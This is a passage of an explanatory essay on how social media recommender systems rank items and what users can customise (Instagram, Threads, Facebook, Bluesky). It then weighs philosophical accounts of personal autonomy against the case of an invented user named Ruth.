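# User autonomy in recommender systems and the value of customisable service options

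## How a recommender ranks items and what a user can change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user from a set too large to browse. Recommender systems produce Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage, Spotify's suggested playlists and the rows of films on Netflix. Billions of people use these services. Nobody reaches the end of such a feed, so the order of the items largely determines which ones a person sees.

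Customisation is any change a user can deliberately make to what a recommender shows. Users have long been able to make small changes, such as hiding a post or unfollowing an account. Since late 2025, people on Instagram, Threads and Facebook have also been able to type what they would like to see more or less of. People on Bluesky, a smaller network of short text posts, can replace the company's ranking with one that someone outside the company wrote.

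Companies present these options as giving users more control. The options may or may not also give users more personal autonomy, which means leading one's life, or part of it, by one's own desires, values and decisions. Some people hold that more options support autonomy, while others hold that beyond some point extra options add little or do harm. A more radical worry is that options cannot secure autonomy when the system has shaped the preferences users choose by. All of these positions depend on how the system works, in particular what the ranking responds to and which parts of it a user can change.

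### From millions of posts to one screen

Most platforms keep their ranking systems private, but the general structure is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray used company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to identify the same sequence on all the major services: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

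Moderation removes items that break the law or the platform's rules, for example on nudity or coordinated fake accounts. Automated filters make most of these removals. Some suspect items stay in the pool with a flag that lowers their score later. Moderation typically removes the same items for everybody, whereas the later stages differ from user to user.

Candidate generation then cuts the pool, which may hold millions or even billions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. Because the pool is so large, the method has to use little computation per item. If a service mostly shows posts from accounts the user follows, the candidates are the new posts from those accounts, plus some high-scoring ones the user missed last time. Other services run a smaller, less accurate version of the model that will later do the ranking. According to X's description of its For You feed, which HackerNoon's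 *Behind the Scenes of Social Feeds* reprints, one component collects posts from accounts the user follows and another retrieves posts from accounts the user does not follow.

In the ranking stage, the system scores each candidate separately and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest score. The top ten items can therefore all be about the same controversy. Re-ranking corrects for this by considering the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in any stretch of the list. The user sees the final list, called the slate, often with advertisements picked by a separate recommender.

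The order of the stages limits what a setting can do. A control that acts only on ranking cannot bring back a post that candidate generation has already dropped. Researchers who study feeds with browser extensions face the same limit. As Greenwood and Garg (2026) point out in *Paper Skygest*, an extension can reorder the posts the platform has sent but cannot access the rest.

An item's position on the slate also matters a good deal. Greenwood and Garg run a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers and found that users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place. The feed is chronological, so the gap can't be explained by a ranking model putting the most likeable posts on top. Newer posts may attract more likes anyway, though, so position may not account for the whole gap.

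### The scoring formula

On the major platforms that have disclosed enough to tell, the ranking score is mainly a weighted sum. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this post, and how long the user will spend looking at it (the "dwell time"). Measured behaviour of this kind goes by the name of engagement. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

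Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P(like) is the probability that the user will like the post if it appears, and likewise for the others. The three negative terms are penalties that grow with the estimated chance that the post comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait. The numbers are illustrative, and a real formula has many more terms, but even this one reflects strong opinions, such as giving the probability of a share ten times the weight of the probability of a like.

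An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose two posts about the same local election reach the ranking stage for the same user. Post A is a provocative take with a slightly misleading headline, and Post B is a calm explainer. Dwell time is measured in minutes, and neither post has any chance of being low-quality news or coming from a fake account.

| Term | Weight | A: prediction | A: points | B: prediction | B: points |
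|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.65 | | 2.35 |

Post A ranks first, even after the clickbait penalty and even though the user is twice as likely to like Post B. Its lead is 0.30 points, and comments add 0.45 points more to its score than to B's. If the user sets the weight on comments to zero, A falls to 2.05 and B to 2.20, so B, the explainer, ranks first. The posts tie when the comment weight is 1, and B leads at any lower weight. The posts and the predictions stay the same throughout, because the user has changed only the judgement about how much a comment is worth.

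On an ordinary platform, the company decides how much weight to give each prediction about a user's behaviour. Thorburn and colleagues describe several approaches. YouTube gives priority to watch time, and TikTok to retention (whether people come back) and time in the app. Some companies use an algorithm to find the weights that best serve a single overriding measure, such as retention. Facebook has used different weights for different users. Weights can also be negative, and Instagram gives a negative weight to the prediction that someone will click "See Fewer Posts Like This". A change to the screen can also require new weights, because a bigger "like" button gets more clicks and each click is then a weaker sign of interest.

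Engagement supplies the core of the score, but platforms also use other inputs, such as the penalties in the formula. A Lawfare article by a group with long experience in and around large platforms, several of them at Instagram, disputes the claim that platforms rank by engagement alone and lists other inputs, including how recent an item is and how users answer surveys. The group has an interest in the matter, but Thorburn and colleagues, working from outside, also concluded that no real platform optimises solely for engagement.

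### What the system learns from

Brown, citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that the system predicts how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity can depend on age, location and social connections, but past behaviour matters most. The resulting groups need not match any category that people would recognise; for example, a recent purchase of a novelty sweater may be more informative than being 40.

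Behaviour such as watching or skipping is an implicit signal, from which the system infers the user's interests. An explicit signal is a statement addressed to the system, such as a rating, a setting or a written request. *Ranking and content*, from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, draws the line differently, classing liking, commenting and resharing as explicit and viewing as implicit. This definition of explicit is a little too broad for questions about user control, because someone who likes a friend's wedding photo is usually addressing the friend, not asking the system for more wedding photos.

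Implicit signals are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but they are hard to interpret. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more, or may have found this one eye-catching but consider the whole genre a waste of time. The user may also have watched out of loathing, or not watched at all because a spouse had started talking. In each case, the recommender records twelve seconds of dwell time and will probably show more videos of the same kind.

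A click on "Not interested" would rule out some of these interpretations, and a typed sentence could rule out nearly all of them. The technical argument for customisation, separate from any argument about autonomy, is that it supplies information that behaviour leaves out. How much it supplies depends on what the option lets a user change.

### What users can change

The narrowest options concern a single item. When an Instagram user marks a recommended post "Not interested", the system stops recommending posts from that author and tries to demote similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. The same menu lets users hide recommendations that contain chosen words. Facebook introduced its version in October 2022 with buttons labelled "Show more" and "Show less", which have since been renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways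 to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that a click temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and others like it. In the example above, a click that lowered Post A's score by more than 0.30 points would rank Post B above it until the effect wore off.

Most recent activity has involved topic controls. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", which launched in the United States on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. It came to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, and is now available worldwide in English. Users open a panel that shows an AI-generated summary of the topics influencing their recommendations, then type in topics they want to see more or less of. Changes made in one part of the app apply in the others. Posts that appear because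 of a listed interest can carry a label such as "From Running", which links to the settings. Instagram sets no expiry date for these choices.

Large language models made this kind of panel possible. Instagram's older system represented related photos and videos only as nearby coordinates in a space of numbers. In a statement reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says a language model can now examine a cluster of content and describe it in ordinary words, which users can read and edit. In June 2026 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that would open the panel with a gesture inside the feed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

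Threads, Meta's network for short text posts, lets users publicly request changes to their feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature in February. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what to show more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. This suits a temporary wish, such as avoiding talk of a television series until one has caught up. But the effects can outlast the three days, because an explicit request can lead to implicit signals that have no end date. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine in *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if people engage with lots of the posts they asked for, the main ranking should learn to keep showing them. Hayes also said that the three-day limit might change.

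Users who want fewer posts about, say, dieting or divorce may not want other people to see a public request. On 16 June 2026, Threads launched "Your Algo", which makes the request private, as WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* reported.

Facebook followed in October 2026 with plain-language controls for its feed and Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can add or remove topics or describe what they want to a chatbot. After they click "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked. In an announcement quoted by Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session. Sunil mentions no end date for a request.

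Topic controls may not help a user who likes a subject but dislikes the shouting about it. In the election example, posts A and B are about the same subject. If "less local politics" lowers both scores by the same amount, both posts sink, but the provocative post still ranks above the explainer. This user needs an option that changes the weights or the goal of the ranking. Facebook's Favorites list does this to a limited extent. Posts from the people and Pages on it appear higher in the feed, and Meta sets no time limit on the choice. But the list changes the weight given to sources, while the comment weight in the example applies to a kind of behaviour. Plain-language requests could in principle do more, since a user can type "fewer arguments" as easily as "fewer elections". Instagram has said that topics are only the start.

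Bluesky goes further and lets users choose the ranker itself. Outsiders design and host "custom feeds", and users pin the ones they like to a navigation bar, reorder them and swipe between them. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends that user's identifier to the outsider's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Greenwood and Garg explain that Bluesky places no constraints on the list, so a custom feed can replace candidate generation as well as ranking. Their own feed, Paper Skygest, takes posts from accounts the user follows, keeps those that link to a site for research papers or contain at least three keywords, and shows the newest first. Other feeds favour trending news or people who seldom post. The choice lasts as long as the user keeps the feed pinned and keeps opening it, and it doesn't change the other feeds. Most users will choose among feeds that other people designed,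 though tools such as Graze let people build one without writing code. Schwarz (2026) reported in *What happens when social media users take back control?* that a research group at Princeton has also made a tool that lets users build their own feeds from scratch.

Other options concern personal data. A non-profiled feed orders items without a profile of the user, for example by time of posting. Instagram's "Following" view comes close: Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a feed of followed accounts in reverse chronological order, with no recommended posts. The feed still depends on whom the user follows, but predictions of engagement no longer set the order, so both the goal of the ranking and its use of data change. Choosing this view does not control what the company records. European law requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative without profiling, but according to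 DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, most of them have made theirs hard to reach or "non-sticky", so that the user has to select it repeatedly.

Time limits do not change the ranking. Meta's *User Control* lists a daily limit, which is only a reminder that appears after a chosen amount of time in the app, and a sleep mode, which holds back notifications during set hours. A user who dismisses the reminder returns to the same feed in the same order.

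## What it means for a user to be autonomous

Whether an option makes a user more autonomous depends on what makes a desire or a decision the user's own. Philosophers have disagreed about this for half a century, and writers on recommender systems have drawn on several of their answers.

An invented user, Ruth, illustrates the differences. She works in a school office. Most nights, from about ten until half past eleven, she watches short clips of politicians and commentators shouting at each other. The habit started during an election campaign, when her cousin sent her a clip. She watched it to the end, and her feed began showing her more like it. She wishes she did not watch these clips. She is also four weeks behind on an evening course in bookkeeping, which she hopes will get her a better job. Nobody stops her from closing the app, and she has never opened its settings.

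Philosophers distinguish autonomy in a single choice or desire (local or "episodic" autonomy) from autonomy over a life as a whole (global or "programmatic" autonomy). Ruth chose her job, her flat and her course, so it would be odd to say that an app runs her life, though it might run her evenings. Some apparent disagreements about users like Ruth arise because one writer is thinking of her evenings and another of her life as a whole.

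### Wanting to want

The best-known account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Ruth has a first-order desire to see the next clip and a second-order desire not to want the clips. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, focused on one kind of second-order desire, the "second-order volition", which is wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to crave the drug, in order to understand the craving, but no second-order volition, because the doctor doesn't want the craving to lead to taking the drug.

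The modern discussion of autonomy starts with Gerald Dworkin and Frankfurt, although Frankfurt was writing about free will. On their hierarchical account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* summarises it, someone acts autonomously if they endorse, through a second-order volition, the first-order desire behind the action. It doesn't matter what the desire is for or what caused it. The account is therefore procedural, meaning that a preference is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way.

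Ruth fails this test. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wants to act on his desire not to take it, though the stakes are lower for her. A neighbour who watched the same clips for the same ninety minutes and was glad to would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on strict versions of this view, even an addict who could not resist the drug is autonomous if he does not object to his addiction.

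Brown applies the hierarchy to recommenders and uses the term "volitional alignment" for acting on desires one wholeheartedly endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. A ranking system can't distinguish Ruth's ninety minutes from her neighbour's, just as it can't distinguish enjoyment from loathing in twelve seconds of viewing.

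Brown's conclusion that recommenders foster misalignment "by design" is a little too strong, since the same system serves the neighbour well. But a ranking built mainly on engagement will tend to keep showing Ruth what she wishes she didn't watch.

Some evidence suggests that many people are in Ruth's position. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which participants could set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Someone's choice to limit their own later behaviour is about as close as an experiment gets to observing a second-order volition, although it doesn't show why the person wanted the limit.

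*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) raises the further concern that recommenders may prevent users from forming second-order desires at all. The paper contrasts active wanting with a "voyeuristic mode" of engagement, in which people look at whatever holds their attention. Users could then become what Frankfurt calls "wantons", beings who don't care which of their desires moves them. The people who restricted their own phones are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because they clearly had formed views about their habits.

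In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson pressed a well-known objection to the hierarchical account, that it leads to a regress. If Ruth's endorsement is what makes a desire her own, something must make the endorsement her own too. Perhaps she wants to stop only because her sister thinks political clips are vulgar. A third-order desire could settle whether she endorses that wish, but it would need the same support, and so on. Frankfurt had suggested that a "decisive commitment" can end the series, and Watson objected that ending it there is arbitrary unless the person has a reason to do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt answered that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. He later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance.

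That fairly describes how people stop deliberating, but it doesn't settle Ruth's case, because part of her thinks somebody ought to be angry about politics. Edwina Barvosa-Carter has criticised the demand for wholeheartedness on similar grounds. People who have inherited conflicting values and traditions can't avoid ambivalence in many decisions, and it seems wrong to count them as less self-governing for it.

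The hierarchy has another weakness, which matters more for recommenders. A hypnotist could implant a second-order desire, and the victim would then pass the test. Similarly, a company could persuade Ruth that watching the clips is a civic duty, which would make her desires agree without removing any clips.

### How the desire came about

One response is to look at a desire's history as well as its place in the hierarchy. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that autonomous people identify with the influences that motivate them (authenticity), and that the process of identification must meet certain procedural constraints ("procedural independence"). It is hard to say which influences destroy this independence. An earlier version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, excludes cases in which others have influenced someone so decisively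 that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". This definition is nearly circular, because it was supposed to explain what makes a choice someone's own.

By 1988 Dworkin had changed the account. A person no longer had to identify with their motives, so long as they had some ability to alter their preferences on reflection and to make the new preferences effective in action. Whether Ruth has this ability depends partly on how the product works. If she could open the settings she has never opened, type "less politics" and make the clips go away, then she has it, and her watching may well be autonomous. If the clips would return within days, or if she is reliably too tired at ten o'clock to do anything but scroll, she lacks that ability.

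John Christman's test is more precise, and writers on recommenders borrow it most. In the 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The person's reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In 2009 Christman restated the test in terms of alienation. In this version, a desire fails if the person, reflecting on its history, would judge it negatively or feel negatively towards it.

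Suppose Ruth learns how her habit formed. Her cousin sent a clip, she watched all of it, and the system found that people with records like hers stay longer and comment more when the clips are angrier. She would very likely object. Her neighbour likes the clips, and by this test the neighbour's desire to watch them is autonomous if the neighbour doesn't mind the same explanation, but not if the neighbour feels used. Under the plain hierarchy, the desire would be autonomous in both cases.

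Christman's test has difficulties too. People can endorse a desire and reject the way they acquired it. Someone whose parents forced them to practise the piano may love playing and still resent the force, and it seems harsh to say that the love of playing is not theirs. Paul Benson raised the opposite problem with the example of an eighteen-year-old student, successful and well liked, who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends heavily on trying to get it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she might not object to them even if she knew where they came from. An influence is therefore more likely to pass the test the more deeply someone has absorbed it. The test is also hard to apply to recommenders in practice, because much of the relevant history runs through a model that nobody can fully explain to Ruth.

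### Making a life, and having reasons of one's own

Joseph Raz based his account of autonomy on a person's life rather than their desires. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described the autonomous person as "a (part) author of his own life", a phrase that *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) takes up. Raz named three conditions for this: the mental abilities to form intentions and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

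Two of Raz's examples show why the number of options is a poor measure of their adequacy. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to live out his days. He can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. In the second, a woman shares a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive. Neither can do much to shape their own life. If a user had only one set of clips, a settings page with forty ways to reorder them would leave her somewhat like the man in the pit.

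Ruth has much more than that, since she is mentally capable and on any evening could study, telephone a friend or go to bed. The remaining condition, independence, is hard to apply because it isn't clear that a recommender manipulates anybody. Graff explains that, on the standard philosophical accounts, manipulation requires an intention or attitude in the manipulator. If a friend happens to suggest a concert on an evening when you feel left out, you may agree for poor reasons, but your friend has not manipulated you. With a feed, it is hard to say who has the intention. Philosophers dispute whether companies can have intentions at all, each employee may truthfully deny having intended the result, and crediting the algorithm with intentions is even more controversial.

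Graff sets manipulation aside, without denying that it may occur, and treats wrongful influence as something like negligence. Other things being equal, influence is wrongful if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Autonomy here has two conditions. People must be able to act for normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count in favour of an action. The reasons they act for must also fit their wider commitments and plans, since otherwise they are merely responding to whatever good reason comes along.

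Graff's example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own life, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. She has a reason to go, since a concert is a good way to spend an evening, but that reason sways her mainly because of a passing mood. If this happens week after week, she never learns French. Graff's account is about patterns like this, so a single evening matters little.

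Ruth's bookkeeping course corresponds to Alice's French. Ruth has some reason to watch political clips, provided they aren't false, since voters should know what is going on. But night after night the clips displace the course, which she has committed herself to. The neighbour might also fail to be autonomous in this way. Someone who enjoys every minute may still have drifted away from plans they never decided to drop, and on Graff's view that person's life is less their own than it could have been.

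Philosophers disagree about how far a user can be wrong about their own reasons. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) describes a deep rift between those who define autonomy purely by structure or procedure and those who also require a capacity to recognise and respond to norms. Graff tries to stay neutral on whether reasons depend on what a person would want after rational deliberation or whether some ends are bad whatever anyone wants. But anyone who has to judge the neighbour's case must choose between these views, because the neighbour may have deliberated carefully and still want the ninety minutes of shouting.

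Graff compares the risk to that of asbestos, because exposing people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can prove that it made a particular person ill. This is a good point about blame, but we know asbestos is dangerous because researchers counted cancers among people exposed to it. For feeds, Graff offers plausible mechanisms and illustrations, and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to future work. The argument establishes what would make a feed wrongful, but whether Ruth's feed is wrongful is an empirical question.

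### Other people and circumstances

Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's social relations and circumstances. Feminist philosophers developed them with cases such as Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife in mind. She willingly wears what her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own wishes as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that she may count as autonomous on Frankfurt's account, because she seems to identify wholeheartedly with deferring. Many feminists think an account with this result is flawed.

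Relational theories differ in how large a role they give to circumstances. On causal versions, relationships and social conditions help or hinder people in developing the abilities autonomy requires. On constitutive versions, these conditions are part of what autonomy is, so inner strength cannot make up for their absence. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited an influential collection on the subject in 2000, also distinguish procedural theories from substantive ones, which build values into their account of autonomy. Strong substantive theories hold that certain choices, such as choosing to be a slave, cannot be autonomous because of their content. Weak ones don't exclude choices by content but require, for instance, that the chooser has self-respect.

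Marina Oshana defends a constitutive view, on which autonomous people have actual power and authority over the choices that shape their lives. A serf lacks these even if he is content with his lord. Ruth resembles the serf in one respect, because the company sets the weights in her feed and can withdraw any option it has given her. But the feed does not decide where she lives, what work she does or whom she sees, so on Oshana's account she is probably autonomous. The answer would be different for a self-employed baker whose customers all find her through the same app.

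The fullest application to social media is *Social Media and its Negative Impacts on Autonomy* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2022), which adopts a weak substantive version and uses Mackenzie's division of autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is the freedom and opportunity to make choices that shape one's life. Self-governance is making decisions that reflect one's own identity and values. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to set one's own ends, which requires self-respect and self-esteem.

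Ruth has a good deal of self-determination. She lacks self-governance in the evenings, because what she does then doesn't reflect her values. The other accounts leave out the dimension of self-authorisation. If Ruth has concluded, after a year of failed resolutions, that she is a weak person, she may no longer treat her wish to stop as worth acting on. That could be why she has never looked for a setting.

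Sahebi and Formosa argue that platforms damage all three dimensions through their control over users' data, attention and behaviour. Much of the argument rests on a claim like Christman's, that users would not endorse their new values if they knew how a recommender had produced them. Sahebi and Formosa give plausible examples, such as a young woman who adopts an ideal of beauty from her feed and then sees advertisements for cosmetics. But the claim about what users would endorse is mostly an assumption, since nobody has asked them. The evidence on self-esteem is also mixed. Sahebi and Formosa cite studies that link heavier use among adolescents to lower self-esteem, but acknowledge other work that found the relationship varies from person to person.

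Relational accounts also risk insulting the people they are meant to protect. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who live under restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", and Andrea Westlund thinks that a woman can freely and authentically accept a subordinate position. Telling the neighbour that the clips cannot really be their own choice invites a similar complaint. On the minimal conception Narayan prefers, a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. Ruth's watching is autonomous by that standard. The standard can help decide when a government may interfere with people, but it is too coarse for comparing two feed designs, because almost any design would pass.

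### A notion that can be measured

Psychologists use "autonomy" in another sense, to mean the experience of acting willingly rather than feeling pushed by a reward, a threat or one's own guilt. Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, alongside competence and relatedness, or connection with other people. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that ask, for example, how free people feel to choose what they do.

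Lav Varshney proposed applying these methods to recommenders in a 2020 position paper, *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*. Varshney observed that AI ethics frameworks call for respect for autonomy but don't formally define it, whereas psychologists have decades of experience measuring it. The methods are practical because a company could give a new control to half its users and compare the two groups' scores, which it can't do with Raz's conditions.

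Ruth would presumably score low on her evenings, since she feels pulled along. The theory also distinguishes between her possible reasons for wanting to stop, which the hierarchy of desires alone does not. She would feel she was stopping willingly if she wanted to stop because she values her course. But if she wants to stop mainly because her sister makes her feel guilty, she would feel pushed whether she stopped or continued, and a control that enforced her wish would only replace one pressure with another.

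The questionnaire's weakness is that it records only how autonomous people feel. The Deferential Wife and somebody under hypnosis might both report that they do everything willingly, even though their autonomy is in doubt.

### The verdicts on Ruth

| Account | Is Ruth's nightly watching autonomous? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (Narayan) | Yes. She is a competent adult and nobody coerces her. | Coercion or a serious impairment |
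| Hierarchical (Frankfurt) | No. She does not endorse the desire that moves her. | She stops minding; or she acts on her wish and stops |
| Ability to revise (Dworkin in 1988) | Yes, if she could change the habit on reflection. | The settings turn out not to work, or she can't bring herself to use them |
| Historical (Christman) | Probably not. She would object to how the habit arose. | She learns the history and does not object |
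| Conditions for a life (Raz) | Her life probably is; the evenings are unclear. | Proof that the feed manipulates her, or the loss of her worthwhile alternatives |
| Reasons and coherence (Graff) | Only partly. The habit keeps displacing her course. | She fits the clips around the course, or decides on reflection to give it up |
| Practical power (Oshana) | Probably yes. She controls the main matters in her life. | She comes to depend on the app for something central, such as her income |
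| Three dimensions (Mackenzie) | No. Her evenings do not reflect her values. | She acts on her values and trusts her own judgement |
| Felt willingness (self-determination theory) | Mostly not. She feels pulled along. | She comes to feel that she watches willingly |

A new option would affect each of these verdicts differently. On the hierarchical account, a "less politics" request helps Ruth if it makes her wish effective, and an option she never uses does nothing for her. On Dworkin's later view, an unused option may still count, because it can be part of her ability to change. Christman's test concerns how her desire began, which no setting can alter, so an explanation of why she sees the clips may help more than a control. For Oshana, it would matter whether Ruth's power is secure or the company can remove the option next month.

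Two of the verdicts would also change if Ruth merely came to like the clips. This is convenient for a company, since getting her used to them may be easier than changing the feed. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shifted to fit the available options without the person noticing or deciding on the change. Accounts that consider only a person's present attitudes provide no way to distinguish such a shift from a real change of mind.

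### What autonomy is not

People are satisfied when they like what they get. The neighbour is satisfied, but whether the neighbour is autonomous depends on the account of autonomy. Ruth could control her feed completely and still be dissatisfied if she asked for serious political journalism and then found it dull.

Wellbeing is also distinct from autonomy. If Ruth's partner deletes the app and changes the password while she is asleep, she may sleep better, catch up on her course and be happier, but she didn't make the decision. If she had asked him to do it, the decision would have been hers. A campaign volunteer who decides after careful thought to watch hours of angry clips a day is acting autonomously, even if the clips make them feel wretched until polling day. The two are still connected because depression and anxiety weaken the abilities people need to run their own lives, as Sahebi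 and Formosa point out.

Governing oneself is also different from having more options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can autonomously make choices that leave them with very few options in future. For example, someone who deletes all her social media accounts and asks a friend to keep the passwords has fewer options afterwards, but she may have governed herself well.

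The feeling of control is the easiest of these to mistake for autonomy, because it is the easiest to produce. Imagine that Ruth opens the settings and finds a slider marked "fewer arguments". She moves it to the left and feels better about her evenings, but the slider isn't connected to anything. If the company then asks users whether they feel in control of their feeds, Ruth will say yes.

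## The case that more options support autonomy

Ruth is happy with the slider only until she learns that it is disconnected. She would then reasonably say that she never had any control over the arguments in her feed. People who think more options support autonomy can start from this reaction. They hold that governing part of your life means being able to make it go differently, so a user who can adjust, replace or switch off a ranking governs more of her evening than a user who can't.

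### Why autonomy needs options at all

Some accounts of autonomy, such as the hierarchical one, require endorsement but not options. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall argues that these accounts are incomplete, using Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit. Wall adds that the man fell in by bad luck, and that nobody pushed, tricked or threatened him. The man may be clear-headed, endorse everything he does and be free of anyone else's will, but he still can't lead his life on his own terms because he has nothing important to decide.

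The man is also miserable, which may be part of why the example is persuasive. Wall therefore turns to someone who is content, using the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between getting what you would choose and controlling whether you get it. This person always gets what they would have chosen, and gets it because they would have chosen it, but they never do any choosing, so they don't shape their life even though it suits them.

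Suppose a company could predict Ruth's considered wishes as well as her impulses, and offered her a feed with no settings. After ten o'clock, the feed would show her two bookkeeping tutorials and her cousin's holiday photos, then stop. If she wanted the shouting clips back next week, they would return before she could ask for them.

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two values in autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. Ruth isn't alienated from her new evenings, because they fit her values, but she has no say over them, so she lacks sovereignty. Enoch also holds that the more control you have over your life, the more autonomous it is.

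Ruth does seem to control the perfect feed when she has a settled preference, since the feed changes whenever her wishes change. But suppose she can't decide whether to stop reading about politics until her exam or keep following the election. There may be no preference to predict until she makes up her mind, and a feed that settles the question for her makes a decision she would otherwise have made herself.

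In another of Wall's examples, you weigh several options and pick the best, then learn that it was the only one available. You get the outcome you wanted, but you would probably think your choice lacked something. The same would be true of an app whose "Lively" and "Calm" tabs showed the same posts.

These examples show less about feeds than about lives, because the man can't climb out of the pit but Ruth can close the app. A printed newspaper has no settings either, and nobody thinks its readers lack autonomy, because they can read another paper or none. Options inside a feed would be necessary only if the feed controlled something important that the user couldn't get elsewhere. Wall calls options "vital" if a person needs them to continue the life they have chosen, as a family farmer needs a market for the farm's produce. A chronological view might be vital for a mother who relies on an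 online group for parents of children with a rare illness and needs to see every post. For most people and most feeds, options could at best be helpful.

### What an extra option adds

In a passage Wall quotes, the philosopher Thomas Hurka observes that choosing realises some options and blocks others. Someone who determines "what she does not do as well as what she does" is therefore more widely active. If two people read the same chronological feed, one because the app offers nothing else and the other after turning down three ranked feeds, the second person has done more.

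Taken literally, Hurka's point means that every alternative adds some autonomy, because it is one more thing to turn down. Wall thinks that even a worthless option can help if the person deliberately forgoes it for something better. But people can't turn down a ranking they have never heard of, and Ruth has never opened her settings. She also doesn't reject the millions of posts that candidate generation drops. She does skip some videos, but as Brown says of watch time, this barely counts as a decision. Hurka's argument therefore supports a few prominent alternatives better than it supports forty settings at the bottom of a menu.

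The philosopher Ian Carter compares choice with money. People value money partly for the particular things they plan to buy, but also because they can use it for whatever they turn out to want. Carter calls this non-specific value. He thinks freedom of choice has it too, so people can have good reason to want options before they know what they would use them for.

Some controls resemble money more than others. A box in which Ruth can type any request is a bit like cash, because she can use it for purposes that nobody at the company foresaw, while a switch that hides posts about one football tournament is more like a voucher for a single shop. People can also save money for later, whereas the company can usually remove a control. A control has non-specific value only if the user can count on it being there when she needs it.

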